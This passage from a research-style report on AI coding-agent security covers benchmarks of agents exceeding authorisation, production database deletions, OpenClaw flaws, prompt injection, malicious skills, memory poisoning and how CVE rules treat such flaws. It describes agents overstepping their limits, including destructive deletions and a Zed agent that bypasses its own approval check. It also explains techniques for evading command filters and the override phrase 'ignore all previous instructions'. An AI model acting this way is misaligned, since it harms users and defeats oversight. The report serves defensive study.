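AuthorizationBench, by contrast, found larger differences between models than between harnesses. Its three harnesses averaged between 18.1% and 19.7%, while its four models ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%. Zhang and colleagues gave every harness the same task description and business tools, which may have removed some of the differences that SNARE found. The large share that SNARE assigns to the harness may therefore hold only for the products, settings and scoring rules it used.

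In the Authorization Drift Benchmark, more capable models were not reliably better at staying within the limits. The models that completed over 90% of tasks broke the limits in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick broke them least often, partly because it completed only 27% of tasks. Splitting planning and execution into separate steps cut one Qwen model's rate from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that stayed within the limits, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

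These failures were mostly avoidable. Cao and colleagues ran eight models up to four times each on every task and found at least one clean success, meaning the agent completed the task without breaking a limit, for 86.18% of the 644 tasks they analysed. Agents completed another 35 tasks only by breaking a limit and never completed the remaining 54. A permitted route therefore usually existed, but on the average task only about a third of attempts were clean successes. A person audited 20 of the benchmark's tasks and found flaws in the permitted route as written in six of them.

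AuthorizationBench found no relation between completing tasks and exceeding authorisation across its 24 combinations, most of which completed over 90% of tasks. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed the overall rate of exceeding authorisation, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

### The task and its consequences

Failure rates also varied with the task. In the Authorization Drift Benchmark, they ranged from 32% for data and research tasks to nearly 50% for productivity and workspace tasks. Repeating a task often produced the same lapse. For the three models that broke limits most, a task that went wrong at least once in four attempts went wrong in about 85% of those attempts on average. The tools and data also differed between tasks, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the request.

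Agents were not clearly more careful when the stakes were higher. Zhang and colleagues built 91 pairs of AuthorizationBench tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action would cause direct harm, such as a financial loss or a privacy breach. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. If an agent oversteps about as often whether or not harm would follow, a harmless overstep, such as either of the DROP TABLE commands in the previous section, is not evidence that the agent would have avoided a harmful one.

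Ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient official procedure, led to more unauthorised actions than prompt injection did. In 87 matched pairs, the rates were 23.5% under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under prompt injection. A defence that only filters out injected text would therefore not prevent many of these failures.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the lower rate, because the agents chose when to ask. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both contacted the user and exceeded its authorisation, the agent asked nothing until after its first unauthorised action.

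### Production accidents without an attacker

Similar failures have happened outside simulations. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze evidently could not stop the agent. According to the AI Incident Database entry cited in *SNARE*, the deletion destroyed 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

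Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that the company PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent involved was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus. Qu and colleagues describe the task as a migration and say that the agent ran the destructive operation without asking anyone to confirm it. The deletion also wiped out the backups, because they were on the same storage volume. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and Claude among others, while many people online blamed him. The dispute is partly about which component had the flaw, but the accident required access to production, the lack of a confirmation step, and backups that the same command could delete, all together.

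These accidents show that an agent can cause serious damage with no attacker present. They don't show one configuration causing different failures, since each is a single event at a different company. They also all involve deletion, which may reflect what gets reported, since a company notices a missing database at once but may never notice a password in a script or a loosened setting. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells data security products, counts 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved. Nobody can calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many agents were in use.

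### Do more kinds of task lead to more kinds of failure?

The claim that a fixed configuration produces different failures in different tasks can be tested by comparing two equal-sized sets of runs, one spread across several classes of task, such as debugging, cleanup and deployment, and the other within a single class. If the claim is right, the first set should produce more kinds of consequential action.

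A little probability shows what is at stake. Let p_c(k) be the chance that one run in task class c produces an action of kind k. In n independent runs of that class, the expected number of different kinds is:

D_c = Σ_k [1 − (1 − p_c(k))ⁿ]

If each run's class is instead chosen at random, the average of p_c(k) across the classes replaces p_c(k). Suppose cleanup tasks lead to a deletion in 20% of runs and never to a leak, while deployment tasks lead to a leak in 20% of runs and never to a deletion. Ten runs of either class produce 0.89 distinct kinds of failure on average, and ten mixed runs produce 1.30. If both classes led to each failure in 10% of runs, mixing them would make no difference.

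Under this formula, mixed runs can never produce fewer kinds of action than single-class runs do on average. The hypothesis must therefore hold on average whenever task classes differ at all, so it is more useful to measure how big the difference is. The hypothesis could still fail for a particular class. For example, an open-ended request to fix whatever is wrong with a system might produce as many kinds of action as all the narrower tasks together.

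In one repeat of OverEager-Gen's 500 scenarios, Claude Code was overeager in 62 runs, which fell into 14 of the benchmark's 24 types. The totals match those for a single model, GLM-4.6, and permission prompts were off throughout. The agent exposed personal data in 6 of 10 scenarios about that risk, overreached on configuration in 9 of 20, and misused credentials in 8 of 30. One of the 14 types is doubtful because the false alarms that human reviewers found were concentrated there.

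SNARE's design builds in much of this variety, so the support is weaker than it looks. Each scenario has traps only for its own type of action. If an agent leaked a password during a cleanup whose traps covered only deletions, the leak would not count. Adding types of scenario therefore leads almost automatically to more types of recorded failure. The files the agent could reach also changed between scenarios, so its full posture varied even though its settings stayed fixed. SNARE recorded failures in scenarios of all 24 types in every harness, but some of these failures may consist only of an extra file.

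The Authorization Drift Benchmark shows that a single task can also lead to four kinds of failure: taking too much data, using a forbidden tool, going beyond the request, and continuing after the job should have ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs that broke a limit involved about 1.5 of these kinds on average, calculated by adding its rates for the four kinds and dividing by its overall rate. Any fair test has to count different kinds of failure within a task as well as differences between tasks.

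The missing experiment would give one agent the same model, harness, files, tools, credentials and approval settings for every task. Researchers would take ordinary requests from several types of work, run each many times, and record every consequential change or disclosure, expected or not. Reviewers who didn't know the task would sort the results into categories fixed in advance. The researchers would then repeat the runs with only one part of the configuration changed, for example by making the database account read-only. If several kinds of failure disappeared together, that would be direct evidence of a shared cause.

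Existing research on permissions doesn't fill this gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the security of the software around agents. None of the access-control papers covered harmless tasks in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked.

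## How design flaws recur across components and products

A lasting flaw can also lie in an agent product's design, where one mistaken assumption leads to many separate bug reports. The best-documented example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack. It can run shell commands, edit files and control a browser. It appeared in November 2025 under another name and became very popular in early 2026, before the project had a mature process for handling security reports.

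Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, studied the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. An advisory is a notice about a reported flaw. It need not have a CVE identifier, and CVEs are counted under their own rules. The researchers sorted the advisories by the component containing the faulty operation and by the stage of an attack in which the flaw would be useful. For some advisories, they also compared the code before and after the fix to identify the developers' mistakes.

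| Component | What it does | Advisories, February | Advisories, mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 40 | 121 |
| Channel input | Receives messages from 15 messaging platforms | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out tool calls such as file operations and browsing | 40 | 69 |
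| Container boundary | Isolates commands from the rest of the computer | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | Installs extensions written by others | 7 | 28 |
| Model context | Holds everything the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Three others | Host system, model provider, messages between agents | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 190 | 470 |

These counts depend on how hard people looked as well as how many flaws existed. The first 73 advisories came from a single coordinated audit, and the command policy fell from first place to third within about two months. Most of the detailed analysis of causes covers the 190 advisories in the February snapshot, so it is less certain that the same causes explain the later 280.

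### Judging a command by its text

OpenClaw keeps a list of shell commands that the agent may run without asking. Its command policy applied this list by examining the text of each command. But before running a command, the shell rewrites that text by joining some lines, removing quotation marks and filling in values. A command whose original text looks harmless can therefore do something quite different when it runs.

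Three flaws that OpenClaw's developers fixed between 22 and 24 February came from the same assumption, that the text of a command reveals what it will do:

- The policy misread a certain kind of line break inside quotation marks and missed a second command hidden there.
- Some programs bundle many smaller tools, including a shell. If a user permanently approved one use of that shell, the policy recorded approval for the whole bundle, and the agent could then run any command through it.
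- The policy banned a dangerous option by its full name, but the program also accepted a shortened name, which the policy let through.

The three flaws were reported and fixed separately, and none of the fixes would have prevented the other two flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the policy interpret each command as the shell would. Alternatively, OpenClaw could start approved programs directly, without a shell. That would prevent misinterpretation of line breaks and quotation marks, but the policy would still need to recognise bundled tools and shortened options.

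*Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, described this difficulty a month before OpenClaw's first release. It explains that a pre-approved command is still risky if an attacker can influence its arguments. Blocking all arguments would make many commands useless, while blocking only the dangerous ones requires knowing every option of every command. The Claude Code rule that refuses `git push` but misses a reworded version has the same weakness.

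Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, which the security company published in June 2026, tested 11 popular open-source agents for this problem. Ten of them left a way for text planted in a web page or project file to trigger a harmful command. They did so in four different ways:

| Design | Agents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the raw text with banned patterns | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Most disguised commands passed, including 16 of 16 in opencode and 22 of 23 in Goose |
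| Split the command into parts, then compare | Cline with optional controls, Roo Code | Few passed: 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 |
| Ask a person, with no automatic check | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once automatic approval is on |
| Run commands in a disposable container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected the computer until the user chose to run commands outside the container |

The figure of 10 out of 11 therefore combines different problems. Only the five agents in the first two rows share OpenClaw's flaw of judging a command by its text. The other five either have no automatic check or depend on a container that users can switch off.

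The attack also has two preconditions. First, the model must issue the destructive command. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the live tests, reliably refused a direct request to run such a command, but issued the same command when the request looked like a routine step in the software build. Second, the agent must run commands automatically or outside its container. According to SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks*, Adversa's lead researcher, Omer Ben Simon, is most concerned about automated build systems, where automatic approval is the default. Adversa AI did not test closed-source agents.

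The eleventh agent, Continue, splits a command the way the shell does, checks commands nested inside it, and asks the user when it can't tell what will run. None of 21 disguised commands got through without a request for permission. But Continue's command-line version ignores those requests in automatic mode, where 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run. The check also interrupts users over many harmless commands. Such interruptions led the three developers in the DROP TABLE case to turn approvals off, so a stricter check could protect fewer people.

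### Treating a changeable name as an identity

OpenClaw's channel adapters, the pieces of code that connect it to messaging platforms, check each sender against a list of people who may instruct the agent. Nextcloud Talk gives every user a permanent ID and a display name that they can change at any time, and the adapter accepted a match on either. If the list contained "alice", any user could change their display name to "alice" and instruct the agent. The Telegram adapter had the same flaw with usernames. If someone on the list gave up their username, whoever claimed it next would gain control of the agent.

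Suwansathit and colleagues found this cause in 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot, including ones for Discord, Matrix and iMessage. Developers had written the adapters separately, each deciding which field to trust. The researchers argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all 13. The project's automated tests didn't catch the problem because they treated matching by name as a feature. When the developers fixed the Telegram adapter, they kept one of these tests and reversed its expected result.

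The paper also attributes all 119 channel advisories to changeable names, but its own breakdown doesn't support this. Of the 35 advisories in February, 10 concerned adapters that failed to verify that a message came from the platform, and 12 concerned leaked credentials or unsafe content. The lack of shared security code is a broader cause that better fits both of these groups and the advisories about changeable names.

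The Telegram fix left usernames in users' existing lists that the new version would reject, so the developers supplied a repair tool that looks up each username and replaces it with the permanent numeric ID. If a stranger had already taken over a username, the tool would presumably have recorded the stranger's ID, so an owner would still need to check the list by hand.

### Why a fix in one layer may not be enough

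Some of the most serious OpenClaw attacks combined flaws in several places. In one example, an attacker could go from a single tool call to full control of the user's computer in three steps:

1. The agent's tools accepted any network address for the gateway, so planted text could make the agent connect to an attacker's server.
2. While connecting, the agent's software sent its access token, which the attacker could then use to log in to the real gateway.
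3. The gateway let anyone who could run commands also edit the list of approved commands. The attacker could approve any command and then run it.

Each of these weaknesses was rated moderate or high severity on its own. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that each component relied on an assumption that was reasonable in normal use. The connection code, for instance, relied on receiving only safe addresses, and the gateway treated anyone trusted to run commands as also trusted to approve them.

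Fixing any one of the three weaknesses would have broken this chain, but attackers could still have used the others in a different one. If the developers had only restricted the network address, an attacker who got a token some other way could still have rewritten the list of approved commands. The developers fixed all three. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend going further, with a single check that considers together who or what started a request, which command it would run, and with which arguments. They give no test results for this proposed design.

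Other attacks avoid the protected layer. One malicious skill posed as a tool for looking up share prices and claimed to need a helper program. The agent would pass the skill's instructions for installing that program on to the user. Users who followed them would run the attacker's program themselves, so OpenClaw's command policy would have no command to check, and improving the policy would not help.

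### What OpenClaw's users and developers report

Most of the advisories describe flaws in OpenClaw's code. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) covers a wider range of problems, including how people set the product up. The researchers collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026, used two language models to pick out likely security reports, and reviewed the 1,218 candidates by hand, keeping 162. They also kept 180 of 358 security-labeled issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page, where developers track problems.

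The researchers matched these 342 reports to CWE entries and found 521 instances of 59 types of weakness. Failures to control access made up 35.3%, exposure of sensitive data 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and complained that it began sending messages without permission. Another post described one setup with a gateway open to outsiders, disabled isolation, unprotected credentials and missing logs. The researchers counted these as separate weaknesses, although together they closely resemble a single APV.

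Each of the 521 instances means only that a report contains evidence of a particular type of weakness, not that anyone confirmed a vulnerability. Some users may have misunderstood their own settings. The researchers found no missed reports in samples of the posts the models rejected, but the largest sample had only 200 posts, so the totals are best read as a minimum. The categories also differ from those in the advisory study, which prevents a direct comparison.

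The comments under the Reddit posts contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. The most common were to restrict what the agent can access (27%) and to isolate it from the rest of the computer (17%). Akhond and colleagues think users are making up for safeguards the product lacks. That is plausible, although people give similar advice about other software.

### Limiting the tools without checking each call

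Developers often build agents from frameworks (ready-made code libraries), so a gap in a framework's default behaviour can affect many products. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three frameworks in June 2026: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The audit covered what happens after the model produces a tool call, particularly whether the default code checks the specific values in the call before the tool runs.

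All three let the developer limit which tools the agent has. By default, none of them checks whether a particular call is authorised. For example, a framework may check that a refund amount is a number, but not whether the shop owes the customer that refund. This effectively leaves the decision to the model, even if its input has just included a malicious email.

In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool call that redirected a merchant's payments to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code carried out the call against a simulated payment system, and a similar demonstration worked in LlamaIndex. The researcher wrote the call in advance, so this shows how the frameworks handle a bad call but not how often a model would make one. In separate simulated attacks on 27 models, the cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9%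 for the flagship models. Companies have a financial reason to use cheaper models for agents that handle many requests, which makes the frameworks' missing check more important.

A framework's makers could reasonably answer that authorisation belongs in the application, where the customers and spending limits are known. Developers can add their own checks or require human approval, and Stripe's servers may apply checks that aren't in the public code. Mellafe Zuvic therefore doesn't claim that the frameworks have CVEs. The flaw arises in a finished product when its developer adds tools with serious consequences and relies on the defaults. An audit of default code can't show how many products have this flaw.

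Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which checks every call against rules that the operator writes and the model cannot change, such as a list of verified payment accounts. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could see why its earlier attempts had failed. The prepared attacks had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted a "not a number" value as a payment amount. Mellafe Zuvic also designed the tests, so these results need independent confirmation.

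### Installed skills that inherit the user's trust

A skill stays available after the session in which someone installs it, so a flaw in how an agent handles skills can affect any later task that uses one. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw. Their program first searches an agent's code for ways text from a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file. It then writes a plausible skill containing a unique marker, runs the agent, and checks whether the marker reaches the operation. The researchers counted a vulnerability only if they also confirmed a harmful effect.

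The researchers found 104 vulnerabilities. Of these, 49 let a skill's author run commands, 27 exposed files, 22 allowed changes to files, five allowed requests to an address the author chose, and one allowed injected code to run. They counted each route separately, so one missing check could account for several of the 104.

The 11 agents shared a design assumption that anything in an installed skill reflects what the user wants. When a tool call was about to run, none could tell whether its contents came from the user or from a skill. Three had approval rules that took skills into account, but only to grant permission more easily. OpenClaw, for example, has a setting that automatically trusts programs supplied with a skill.

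The main tests used permissive settings that let agents run without asking for approval. Eight of the agents have an approval layer that users can configure, and they accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities. The researchers repeated those 89 attacks under the strictest settings usable with no person present, and 31 (34.8%) still worked.

In nine of the 31 cases, the agent never consulted the rule that should have stopped it. Six were in Kimi Code CLI, which accepted the user's rules against running commands and editing files but never loaded them. The other three were in OpenClaw, whose default way of running local commands skipped the approval settings. Anyone who inspected these rules and settings would have wrongly believed that they restricted the agents.

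In the other 22 cases, the approval layer worked as its developers intended but didn't cover the operation. OpenClaw had 19 of these, because its approvals applied to commands but not to its tools for reading and writing files. In Hermes, a rule blocked the command line, but a file-search tool started its own shell, which the rule didn't cover.

The 31 vulnerabilities that survived (34.8%) were unevenly spread across products. OpenClaw had 22 of them, while OpenCode, Cline and Mistral Vibe had none. Approvals may not have stopped all of the other 58. The researchers found direct evidence of blocking in 40 of those cases, but in the remaining 18 the attack didn't happen again, which may have been chance.

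Wang and colleagues also pasted the text of each malicious skill into an ordinary message to the agent. Only 33 of the 104 attacks worked this way. One likely reason is that the agents give skills special treatment. OpenClaw, for instance, instructs the model to read and follow any skill that matches the task. But the comparison favours skills, because the researchers had selected attacks that had already succeeded as skills. Some of those would probably have failed on a second attempt, even as skills. All the tests used a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and other models might be easier or harder to mislead.

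To see whether ordinary skills use the same routes, the researchers ran 633 existing ones. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%), text from the skill reached a sensitive operation by one of the vulnerable routes. This doesn't mean the skills were malicious, but an attacker may need to change very little. The researchers turned 15 of the skills into working attacks, mostly by replacing a web address with one they controlled.

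### False memories that outlast a session

A false memory can affect an agent's later tasks without anyone installing anything. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the process into three stages: the agent writes something to its long-term memory, retrieves it in a later session, and uses it. Suppose an agent reads a web page claiming that the user wants all invoices sent to a certain address, and saves this as a preference. When the user asks it to send an invoice a month later, the agent retrieves the false preference and sends the invoice to a stranger.

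The attack fails if any stage fails. Many memory systems retrieve only the entries that seem most relevant to the current request, so they may never retrieve a false one. But Claude Code loads the first part of a memory file in every session, so a false note there would reach the model each time.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that the same planted text could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models save invented facts about a user. These memories could affect how an agent used its tools after the original text was gone. Instructions warning the models about such text worked inconsistently. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems on 155 tasks that each ran over several sessions. All five were vulnerable, but the effects differed substantially between them.

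A false memory is difficult to investigate because its only trace in a later session may be what looks like the user's own preference. Deleting the web page it came from doesn't remove the copy in memory.

One OpenClaw advisory shows how an agent's memory can record the wrong source for an instruction. When one agent session sent a message to another, OpenClaw stored the message as if the user had written it, and the memory system could then save it as the user's instruction. The developers' fix labels such messages with their origin and keeps them out of memory.

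### When an agent uses a flawed library

Agents also contain ordinary open-source libraries, whose flaws often have a CVE identifier and a patch. Such a flaw can have effects inside an agent that it wouldn't have elsewhere. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) set up agent tasks to trigger 52 known library flaws and traced the effects. The flaw had a security effect in 51 cases, and in 32 of those the effect reached the text the model read next. In another 15, it appeared in the tool's result but the harness removed or lost it. In the remaining four, it never appeared in the result.

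For example, some versions of Requests, a widely used Python library for contacting websites, have a flaw (CVE-2024-47081) that can send a saved credential to the wrong server. In a test with the OpenCode agent, the credential also came back in the tool's result. OpenCode then saved it in the session history and included it in its next request to the model. Updating Requests would prevent new leaks but wouldn't remove the copy in the history, so the organisation would also have to replace the credential.

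A flaw can also have an effect that the tool doesn't report to the model. A vulnerable version of mobile-mcp, a connector for controlling phones, saved a screenshot outside the intended folder. The tool's result didn't mention this, so someone who read only the agent's conversation would have missed it.

Ji and colleagues then examined five agent harnesses in a setting closer to normal use. The harnesses' libraries had 303 known CVEs between them. They found 25 cases in which an agent could reach the flawed code through its normal functions. Nine of these produced a security effect, and in five of those nine the effect reached the model. The nine cases came from only five different flaws, because the Requests and mobile-mcp flaws each appeared in three harnesses.

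In the other 16 cases, Ji and colleagues either found no effect or lacked the evidence to attribute one to the flaw. They caution that a flaw with no effect in one test could still do harm with different inputs. A scan that lists 303 CVEs therefore doesn't show which ones matter in a given agent, or how far their effects will spread. The tests also don't show how often the effects occur in practice, because the researchers chose conditions that would trigger the flaws.

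## Which agent flaws receive public identifiers

CVE identifiers cover faults in released products and mostly leave out flaws that an organisation creates through its own settings. The Requests flaw that exposed a credential through OpenCode has an identifier, and so does the overly broad command list in early versions of Claude Code. The three developers' setup in the DROP TABLE case has none and would be very unlikely to get one. Product faults are harder to separate from settings flaws in agents, because suppliers choose the default settings and many attacks depend on text that a model happens to follow as instructions.

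### How an assigner decides

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's assignment rules took effect on 25 August 2026. It applies to the CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organisations that assign identifiers. Most of its tests for what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, so two CNAs can reach different answers about the same flaw. For an agent flaw, the rules come down to five questions:

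1. **Does a product have a vulnerability?** The definition covers weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". If the supplier says its product has a vulnerability, the CNA should agree.
2. **Does the flaw come from a setting?** CNAs should count insecure defaults (rule 4.1.3), especially if they are surprising, poorly documented or directly exploitable. They should not count a well-documented or commonly understood change from the default that an authorised user made (4.1.3.5).
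3. **Does the flaw only let someone evade an inherently imperfect detector?** Then it should not count, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability (4.1.6).
4. **How many vulnerabilities are there?** Flaws that the supplier can fix independently of each other should get separate identifiers (4.2.11). If the CNA can't tell whether two flaws are independent, it should assign one (4.2.12).
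5. **Will the flaw become public, and who should assign the identifier?** CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first opportunity. If it declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours and the flaw is already public, an organisation higher in the programme decides.

CNAs must not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and the rules list artificial intelligence as an example (4.2.3). A CNA therefore can't refuse a flaw just because it involves an AI agent, but the flaw still has to pass the same tests as any other. If a CNA remains unsure after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier.

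### Four cases

The first two cases date from 2025. The rules are not retroactive, so applying version 4.2.0 to them only shows how a CNA would treat similar flaws now.

The Claude Code flaw, CVE-2025-55284, is an insecure default. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, calls it a "Permissive Default Allowlist". According to NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an attacker could exploit it reliably only by getting untrusted text into the model's context. Prompt injection was therefore one step in the attack, but the identifier covers the command allowlist, which Anthropic could fix. If a developer had made a safe allowlist equally broad by hand, the exposure would have been the same, but rule 4.1.3.5 recommends against assigning an identifier in that case.

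The Zed flaw, CVE-2025-55012, qualifies regardless of how defaults are treated, because it violates an explicit security policy. Zed's agent was supposed to ask before running certain commands. According to GCVE (2025), a European-hosted vulnerability database, the agent could bypass this check by creating or editing a project's configuration file, which then caused commands to run. The record describes the agent itself as exploiting the flaw and mentions no outside attacker. This suggests that a CNA can accept a broken permission check as a vulnerability even if an overeager agent might bypass it during a harmless task.

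A flaw can also qualify for an identifier when a permission check runs but shows the user too little. NVD's *CVE-2026-25805 Detail* describes a later Zed flaw in which the editor asked for permission to use a tool without showing the values it would pass to the tool. A user could approve a familiar tool without seeing a malicious value.

The third case is a prompt injection that only evades a filter. Suppose an attacker rewords an instruction so that an injection detector misses it, but the agent has no tool to carry it out. Under rule 4.1.6, this should not receive an identifier, because such detectors are expected to miss some attacks. An identifier could be appropriate if a programming error made the detector skip every message above a certain length. It could also be appropriate if the agent sent confidential files to the attacker, but the vulnerability would then be the missing control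 on sending files, and evading the filter would be one step towards exploiting it.

CNAs sometimes assign CVE identifiers to prompt injections with modest effects. *CWE-1427*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), lists CVE-2026-126767, a flaw in the chat assistant of the monitoring product OpsTree REMS. A logged-in user could make the assistant reveal its hidden instructions, which might help an attacker write further injections. The CNA, the security company VulnCheck, rated the flaw medium severity.

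In the fourth case, a team turns off approvals on an agent that has production access. If the setting is documented and an authorised person changed it, the case should not receive an identifier under rule 4.1.3.5. A CVE record must also identify at least one affected product, and there is no suitable one here because the harness works as documented and the company's own combination of agent, credential and database was never publicly available.

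Whether an agent flaw receives a public identifier can depend on whether the supplier made the unsafe choice. SingCERT's *Security Bulletin* (2026), from Singapore's national computer emergency response team, lists a critical flaw in Ruflo, a harness that works with Claude Code and Codex. Before version 3.16.3, Ruflo's default deployment exposed its MCP bridge, the part that passes requests to connectors.

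Malicious skills are another gap in coverage because the rules forbid CNAs to treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. This would exclude the fake share-price skill aimed at OpenClaw users. A CNA may still assign an identifier to a legitimate product that someone has modified to be malicious, or to a flaw in how an agent handles skills.

### Suppliers make different choices

Suppliers that act as CNAs for their own products have their own policies. OpenAI (2025) says it will not assign identifiers for misconfigurations and generally will not reserve them for flaws on its own servers. It also excludes jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its content rules, and directs people to report them elsewhere.

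Amazon, by contrast, assigned CVE-2026-136267 to a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted coding environment, although customers had nothing to install. According to CIRCL's page, an attacker could plant content that ran commands in a subscriber's environment when the agent repeated it. The flaw affected agents running certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The record lists Kiro Web as the affected product and mentions the models only in its description, so a search by product name would not show that the risk depended on the model.

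These differences make it hard to compare suppliers by their number of CVEs. A company that assigns identifiers to flaws in its hosted services may appear less secure than one that fixes similar flaws without assigning any. Someone who disagrees with a supplier's refusal to assign an identifier can appeal, and if the flaw is public, the decision can pass to another part of the CVE Program. But someone outside the supplier has to know about the flaw first.

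### One cause, several identifiers

Agents share libraries, protocols and mistakes, so the counting rules matter. Whether products share faulty code, or only the same mistaken idea, determines how many identifiers they get:

| Situation | Identifiers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several products contain the same faulty code | One for all of them | Three harnesses include the same flawed version of Requests |
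| Separate code contains the same mistake | Usually one for each product | Two suppliers independently write agents that trust changeable usernames |
| Products misuse another product or a specification that has a secure way of use | One for each known vulnerable implementation | Public products built on LangChain omit a necessary check on refunds |
| The specification has no secure way of use | One for the specification | A connector protocol requires every client to send passwords unencrypted |
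| Two conditions cause a flaw only in combination | One | A memory error occurs only after a number overflows |

An identifier for the missing refund check would normally go to the finished product, not to LangChain. If the product is an in-house agent, it would not normally get an identifier.

Each identifier corresponds roughly to a separate repair, so this way of counting is useful for fixing products but less useful for showing that several repairs address the same design flaw. For example, OpenClaw's channel adapters repeated the mistake of trusting changeable names, but the developers could fix each adapter separately. The rules encourage CNAs to explain how identifiers are related when that would help, but they don't provide an identifier for the shared cause.

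Combinations of weaknesses have the same problem. The three weaknesses that together gave an attacker control of an OpenClaw user's computer could each qualify for an identifier, since the developers could fix each one alone, but the route through all three would not get its own. At a July forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys called for CVE information to show such routes better (CVE Program, 2026).

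### What CWE-1427 covers

A CVE record must also give the type or cause of the flaw, preferably using CWE. The obvious entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", which MITRE added in November 2024. It applies when a product builds a prompt from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell user input from the developer's instructions.

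MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes a program that asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The program expects two identifiers from the user, but an attacker adds an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem about parrots. The developer can fix this by rejecting any input that isn't a CWE identifier. The same fix doesn't work for an email agent, because a legitimate email can contain almost any sentence.

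MITRE's notes for analysts restrict the entry further. They should use it only if the product failed to neutralise input while generating a prompt. A different entry might be needed in three situations:

- The product accidentally put sensitive information in the prompt.
- The product built the prompt from a third-party source it should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection.
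- The attack was a jailbreak.

The second of these is awkward for agents, whose most serious injections often arrive in web pages, emails and project files. The notes don't forbid analysts to use CWE-1427 for indirect injection, but they encourage them to look for another cause, which may be more helpful for fixing the product. For instance, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* includes CWE-1426, which covers products that don't adequately check a generative model's output. It fits a harness that issues a refund merely because the model produced the tool call.

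GitHub assigned both of the 2025 identifiers discussed above and described the flaws in ordinary security terms, using neither AI entry. It classified the Claude Code flaw as operating system command injection (CWE-78) and the Zed flaw as improper access control (CWE-284) and authentication bypass by an alternate route (CWE-288). A search for CWE-1427 would therefore miss both products.

Such a search would also return at least one irrelevant result. In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 CVE records that cited CWE-1427. One, for the IBM i operating system, described a program that loads a library without specifying its location. The record doesn't mention a language model, and IBM probably meant CWE-427, which covers unsafe search paths. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many prompt injection flaws CVE contains.

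MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced CWE 5.0 on 28 October. The new version can record which phase of AI development introduces a weakness, and it can mark entries as overlapping. The advice on when to use CWE-1427 did not change.

### A draft playbook and a pilot for AI companies

In October 2025, the CVE Program's AI working group presented a draft playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products, according to the minutes of CVE Board (2025). The playbook aims to clarify when flaws in these products should receive CVE identifiers. It covers prompt injection, as well as deserialization bugs, which can cause a program to run malicious code while loading a model file.

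The working group said most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The Claude Code and Zed cases fit this pattern. The Board wanted precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits. It had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. Adding case studies to the CVE website had broad support and could help CNAs treat similar agent flaws more consistently. The assignment rules that took effect in August 2026 contain no separate test for AI products.

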